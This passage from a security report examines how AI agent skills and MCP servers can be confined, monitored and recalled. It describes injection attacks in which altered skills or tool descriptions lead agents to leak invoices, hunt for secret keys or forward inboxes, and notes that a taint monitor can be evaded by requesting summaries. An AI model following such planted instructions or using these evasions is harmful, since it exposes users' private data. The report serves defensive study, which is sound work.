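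Bhardwaj proves that a skill with no reported violations stays within its declared access, as long as the analysis models the skill's behaviour. On 540 test skills, half of them malicious, the analysis missed 7.4% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It took about half a millisecond per skill. But the proof doesn't cover code that a skill fetches later. Email also isn't one of the eight resources it covers, so the analysis might miss an instruction to add a hidden recipient to the user's messages.

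SkillFortify doesn't enforce its limits while a skill runs. Bhardwaj gives only a design for runtime enforcement and leaves signing and attestation to future work. The case for pinning with tight permissions therefore depends on an agent program that blocks actions outside the limits.

Such a program would help most individual users more than attestation would, because it also works against pages and servers that nobody can attest. Attestation is worth the extra effort when an outsider needs to know that the limits are switched on. In the invoice example, *p* may be the most useful value in the evidence, since it lets the invoice server refuse any agent whose permissions are too broad.

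A marketplace has little reason to demand this evidence, since it usually doesn't release data while a skill runs. It could instead publish a signed list of hashes for the skill versions it has reviewed, and remove a hash when someone finds a problem with that version. Companies that use attestation could load the list into their verifiers, and everyone else's installers could check it before accepting an update.

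## Limiting the damage through permissions, monitoring and recall

An invoice server gains little from checking an agent's permission settings if those settings allow almost everything. No check can guarantee what a skill will do later, so it is safer to assume that any skill may become harmful and to use tight settings to limit the damage it can do. This follows the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 and which holds that a program should have only the access its job requires.

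### What a confined skill could still do

Several limits can be combined. Permissions list what a skill may do, such as reading one folder. A sandbox keeps a program from seeing the rest of the machine. A network allowlist blocks a program from contacting any site that isn't on the list. The agent program can also withhold the user's passwords and keys from a skill, and give it only a token that works for one service and expires when the task ends.

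The pdf-processing skill would need to read the invoice folder, write to an output folder, run its two scripts, and contact the text-recognition server and the author's page of invoice layouts. It would need a token for the server and no other credentials. If it were allowed only this access, an update that searched the machine for login keys would find none, and a script that tried to send invoices to an unfamiliar address would fail.

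A malicious author could still get the invoices, because the author's website is on the allowlist. The author could change the instructions so that the agent adds the text of each invoice to the web address when it requests the page of layouts, then read the invoices in the site's logs. Moving the layouts into the skill's folder would remove the need for that connection. The operator of the text-recognition server could keep copies of scanned invoices, since the skill has to send them there. An altered script could also write false totals into the spreadsheet, because the skill uses the script to write totals there.

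### Why skills are hard to confine

The skill format does little to support permissions. Its only permission-like field, allowed-tools, is optional, and according to Agent Skills, support for it may vary between agents. The format has no field for credentials, and authors can mention network access only in a free-text compatibility note. Soon after the specification's release, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it "quite heavily under-specified", though he liked how short it was. Pandey and colleagues add that even an accurate list of tools wouldn't establish what a skill can do, because permission to run a shell command or a script covers nearly everything else.

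A skill also shares the agent's session. A phone app runs as a separate program, so the phone can identify which app is requesting the microphone. When an agent follows SKILL.md, the request to open a file comes from the agent, just as it would if the user or another skill had prompted it.

Pandey and colleagues studied 6,309 listings, half of which could run shell commands. They found 397 listings that could both reach credentials and send data out. An overlapping group of 628 combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta". A marketplace could have people review all of these listings.

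The scanner rated 1,621 listings as highly or critically exposed and classified 1,306 of them as harmless in intent. Those 1,306 matter most for later changes, because anyone who took over a publisher's account would gain wide access. More popular skills also tended to carry more risk. On ClawHub, the share rose from 62.4% in the least downloaded group to 69.6% in the most downloaded.

Three of the five researchers work at Metano Labs, which built and runs the scanner, and no outsider has evaluated the scanner. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, 84% got the same verdict. They also ran nearly every skill in a sandbox, where only about one in twelve used a shell. Many skills may work without a shell, but a single short run exercises only part of a skill, so it isn't safe to remove permissions based on tests like this.

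### Confining MCP servers

An MCP server is easier to confine because it is a separate program. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts Android's permission system to these servers. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists general capabilities such as reading files or using the network. When an agent first uses the server, the user turns these into specific permissions, such as reading one folder or contacting one web address. AgentBound then starts the server in a container, a type of sandbox, with only the access that both the manifest and the user allow.

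The researchers tested AgentBound on 15 malicious or vulnerable servers, most of them from public collections. It blocked nine attacks, including all those that tried to reach files, commands or sites outside the server's limits. One was a rug pull in which a weather tool changed its own description after the third use to instruct the agent to look for secret keys in a configuration file. AgentBound didn't stop a tool description that redirected cryptocurrency payments, because the payment tool was allowed to make payments. The container added at most about 0.4 seconds to a server's startup and under a millisecond to each later operation.

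Bühler and colleagues had language models draft the manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers, and report an accuracy of 80.9%. That figure rests on very few replies. When the researchers asked the developers of 96 servers to check the drafts, 17 accepted them and four rejected them. The better evidence comes from 48 servers for which the researchers wrote manifests by hand. The drafts matched these on 787 of 816 entries, and most of the errors were missing capabilities, which would make a server fail rather than give it too much access.

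AgentBound downloads and installs a server's package before it closes the network, so a malicious installation script could apparently send out anything the container can read. The Paperclip attacker added a script that ran at installation. AgentBound also can't confine a remote server, because the code runs on the server operator's machine.

### Confining skills

AgentBound gives permissions to servers, so it doesn't control what an agent does after reading a skill's instructions. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill its own manifest and checks the agent's actions against it. Before the agent runs a shell command, a small helper agent reads the command and any script it starts, and works out what access they need.

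In one test, an attacker had added a plausible backup step to a skill for editing Word documents. The backup script sent the document to the attacker's server. The skill's manifest didn't allow it to send data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

The researchers wrote manifests for the clean versions of 50 skills and then tested altered versions, a setup that resembles a malicious update. The table shows the results for attacks disguised as ordinary steps.

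| Agent and model | Successful attacks, of 50, without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard | Legitimate tasks completed without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 27 | 39 of 42 | 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 | 3 | 40 of 41 | 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 29 of 41 | 29 of 41 |

Overall, SkillGuard reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.3% to 20.7%. Some of the remaining attacks used only permissions that the skill needed. An altered email skill forwarded the user's whole inbox to an outsider, which requires the same access as sending a normal email. Pan and colleagues suggest limiting skills to particular web addresses, but the forwarded emails could still go out through the approved email service.

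The test used small models, and stronger ones may refuse more of the attacks. It also automatically approved every permission in the manifest, so an attentive user might have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded.

### Permissions that depend on the request

Whether a skill's action is excessive can depend on what the user asked for. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a skill called deep-work that tracks periods of concentrated work. A user who asks for a graph of the past week needs the skill only to read its records and draw the graph, but the skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the user's command history.

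Their test considers an action *a* and a user request *p*. Let *T* be the set of risky types of action, such as reading sensitive data or sending data out. The action is excessive if

type(*a*) ∈ *T* and (not Auth(*a*, *p*) or Unnec(*a*, *p*))

Auth(*a*, *p*) means that the request authorises the action. Unnec(*a*, *p*) means that the agent can complete the request without the action. To check this, SkillScope removes the action, runs the skill again and compares the results.

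SkillScope found at least one excessive action in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or just under 10%. It can also rewrite a skill so that these actions happen only when a request calls for them. In tests, this cut excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks. But an update would replace the rewritten files, so someone would have to repeat the analysis for each new version.

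Permissions can also outlast the version the user granted them to. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proposes checking whether the skill and everything it depends on are still the exact versions that received permission. The pdf-processing skill would then lose its access if either extract.py or the PDF library changed. This would protect strongly against bad updates, but the user would also have to renew the permissions after every legitimate update.

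### Following sensitive data

A permission to upload files applies equally to an invoice and a holiday photo. A monitor can try to tell them apart with taint tracking. The monitor labels sensitive data when the agent reads it, passes the label on to anything the agent makes from that data, and blocks labelled data from going to untrusted places.

Badhe and Tiwari built a monitor that combines taint tracking with a permission check before every tool call. They tested it on attacks that used forbidden tools, leaked sensitive data, or combined harmless skills into a harmful sequence. All the attacks succeeded without the monitor, and 23% succeeded with it. The monitor blocked 87% of unauthorised operations but tracked sensitive data correctly only 66.67% of the time.

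The monitor's labels follow exact text, so if the agent summarises an invoice, the summary isn't labelled as sensitive and the monitor lets it out. An attacker can therefore get around the monitor by asking for a summary. Badhe and Tiwari don't report how many attacks they ran, and their unprotected system had no checks at all, so a real agent's rates could be quite different.

A cruder rule would avoid the labelling problem. After the agent reads an invoice, the agent program could let it contact only the company's own servers for the rest of the session. This would also keep the agent from sending out summaries of the invoice, but it would stop the agent from looking up a supplier's phone number online.

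### Faults in the agent program

Permissions work only if the agent program enforces them correctly. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 446 security flaws that OpenClaw disclosed between late January and mid-May 2026. The largest group, 77 flaws, let someone bypass an authorisation check. Another 31 let someone reach files outside a permitted folder.

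An agent program might check a permission only after the action has taken effect, or run a skill's setup code before checking whether the skill is allowed. Reviewing the skill would not reveal either fault, because the fault is in the agent program. Every part of a program like OpenClaw also runs with the user's full privileges, so nothing inside the program limits the damage one faulty part can do.

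The count doesn't show that OpenClaw is less secure than its competitors, since researchers have examined it closely and the study covered no other program. Automated searches for more such flaws still need a lot of human work. Zhang and colleagues wrote search rules that pointed to the right file for 67% to 75% of the flaws they had set aside for testing. But when they ran the rules on OpenClaw's current code, only six of the 50 warnings they checked were correct.

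The most important limits should be enforced outside the agent program. If the operating system or a container blocks network access, a bug in the agent's own permission check can't restore it. Bühler and colleagues use this approach for MCP servers, although they note that a flaw in the container software could still let an attacker escape.

### Lost work and too many prompts

Limits also block legitimate work. In the SkillGuard test, all the lost tasks were in Codex CLI, which completed eight fewer of its 41 tasks. Pan and colleagues think incomplete manifests may explain this. Codex CLI's average running time also rose from 190 to 365 seconds, partly because the agent made a new plan whenever SkillGuard blocked an action. Users who often run into these blocks may turn the protection off.

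The agent program could ask the user instead of blocking the action, but people soon stop reading frequent prompts. A user who opens 20 invoices a day, each needing three approvals, would face 15,000 approvals over 250 working days, of which perhaps one matters. Pandey and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to security warnings, and doubt that repeated warnings at installation would be enough.

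SkillGuard lets users allow an action once, allow it for the session, or deny it. Approval for the session keeps the original limits, so permission to read one folder doesn't extend to the others. Asking only when a skill needs new access would be better. An update to pdf-processing that fixed the order of table columns would then cause no prompt, while one that needed to contact another website would. This would make per-skill permissions useful against later changes even if the user rarely looked at them. The prompts would become tiresome if legitimate updates often needed more access, and none of these studies measured how often they do.

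### Who can disable an installed copy?

Permissions limit the harm a bad skill can do while it is installed, and a recall can shorten that time. Browser and phone companies can recall software because they control the program or system that runs it. When Google removed The Great Suspender from its store in 2021, Chrome also disabled the copies people had installed and warned them about malware. Firefox regularly checks a list of blocked extensions, and Google can disable or remove harmful Android apps through Play Protect. Companies don't always use this power, so people who had installed the malicious extensions in ThaiCERT's warning remained at risk after the stores removed those extensions.

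Skill marketplaces usually control only the listing. In the Paperclip case, Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of the report, but that didn't delete the installed skill folders on users' machines. Someone who later ran an update command might get an error about a missing repository instead of a warning about malware. An installer that skips pinned skills might not report the error at all.

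| Who | What they can do about an installed copy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| User | Delete the folder | Has to learn about the problem |
| Marketplace or code host | Remove the source and publish a warning | Can't reach the user's folder |
| Employer | Delete the skill from managed computers | Covers only its own staff |
| Developer of the agent program | Make the program refuse to load the skill | Covers only that program |

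The agent program's developer is in the best position to act, because the program reads SKILL.md whenever the agent uses the skill. But dozens of agent products can load the same skill, so a recall would work much better if they all accepted a shared list of recalled skills.

### How a skill recall could work

Suppose version 1.5 of pdf-processing steals invoices. The marketplace could add that version's hash to a signed list of withdrawn skills, which agent programs would download every day. Before loading a skill, the program would check the list for its hash. If the hash was there, the program would block the skill, keep its folder for investigators, and show the user when the agent had last used the skill. This check would run on the user's machine, so the marketplace wouldn't need to know who had installed what.

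An attacker could evade a hash of the whole folder by changing one character. Hashes of individual files would catch more copies. The Paperclip attacker put an identical setup guide in seven places, so one hash would have found all seven, along with unaltered copies in other people's repositories. If a skill turned bad because someone rewrote a web page, the folder would stay the same, so the list would have to name the page's address or withdraw the skill altogether.

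A recall can't bring back stolen data. Some versions of the Paperclip malware deleted the downloaded program after running it, so finding no trace on the disk is weak evidence that it never ran. Zenity Labs advises users to search their network logs for connections to the attacker's server. They should also replace any credentials the malware could have read, unless they can rule out that it ran. A recall notice that only announces the skill's removal would leave out the advice users most need.

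### Incident records

The attacker's two Python packages each received a public identifier, such as MAL-2026-10484, in OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages that security tools can search automatically. Zenity's report gives no such identifier for the skills.

Shared records could have exposed the skills much earlier. The skills' setup guide had been downloading malware from a server since 11 July, and the Python package that researchers caught on 13 July sent stolen data to the same server. A search of listed skills for that server's address would have found the guide 19 days before Zenity did. Marketplaces can search the text of their skills this way whenever someone reports a new malicious address, without reviewing every update again.

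A good record would include the publisher's name, the affected versions, their hashes, the dates, and the addresses the malware contacted. It should also explain how users can check whether the malware ran.

### The danger of a remote off switch

A company that can disable malware remotely can also disable other software or content. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles because the seller didn't have the rights to the book. A competitor, a court or a government could press a marketplace to disable skills that aren't malware.

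Even a justified recall can interrupt people's work. When Chrome disabled The Great Suspender, many users lost the tabs it had put to sleep. Mistakenly recalling a payroll skill on the last day of the month could do more harm than a minor flaw in the skill. A marketplace shouldn't recall a skill only because a scanner flagged it, since the update check Badhe and Tiwari tested flagged 37% of honest updates. A person should confirm the problem, and the publisher should be able to appeal.

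The recall list would also attract attackers, who might use it to disable security tools on thousands of machines. They could do much less harm if the list could only stop skills from loading and never install a replacement. The marketplace could also require several people to sign each entry and record all entries in a public log. Individual users could be allowed to override a recall after reading the reason, while companies could deny their staff that choice. Some users would override a correct recall, but that seems acceptable if it lets people keep control of their own computers.

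### What the law requires

The closest European law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules began to apply on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users.

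The Act doesn't mention agent skills, so whether it covers them depends on its general definitions. It applies to software supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge, and it defines software as computer code. If a skill includes scripts, the Act probably covers it when a company sells it, but generally not when a hobbyist shares it for free. A skill that contains only prose might not count as software, though a court could decide otherwise.

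Marketplaces probably don't have to report a stranger's malicious skill under these rules. According to the Act's introductory text, hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself make the host a distributor. Commercial agent programs fit the definitions much better, and if attackers exploited a faulty permission check in one, its developer would have to report it. The law is therefore more likely to lead to reports of flaws in agent programs than of malicious skills, whose publishers are unlikely to report their own attacks.

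A company that uses the skill may have its own duty to report the theft. If stolen invoices contain personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally requires the company to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If nobody tells the company that the skill was malicious, the people named in the invoices may never learn of the theft.
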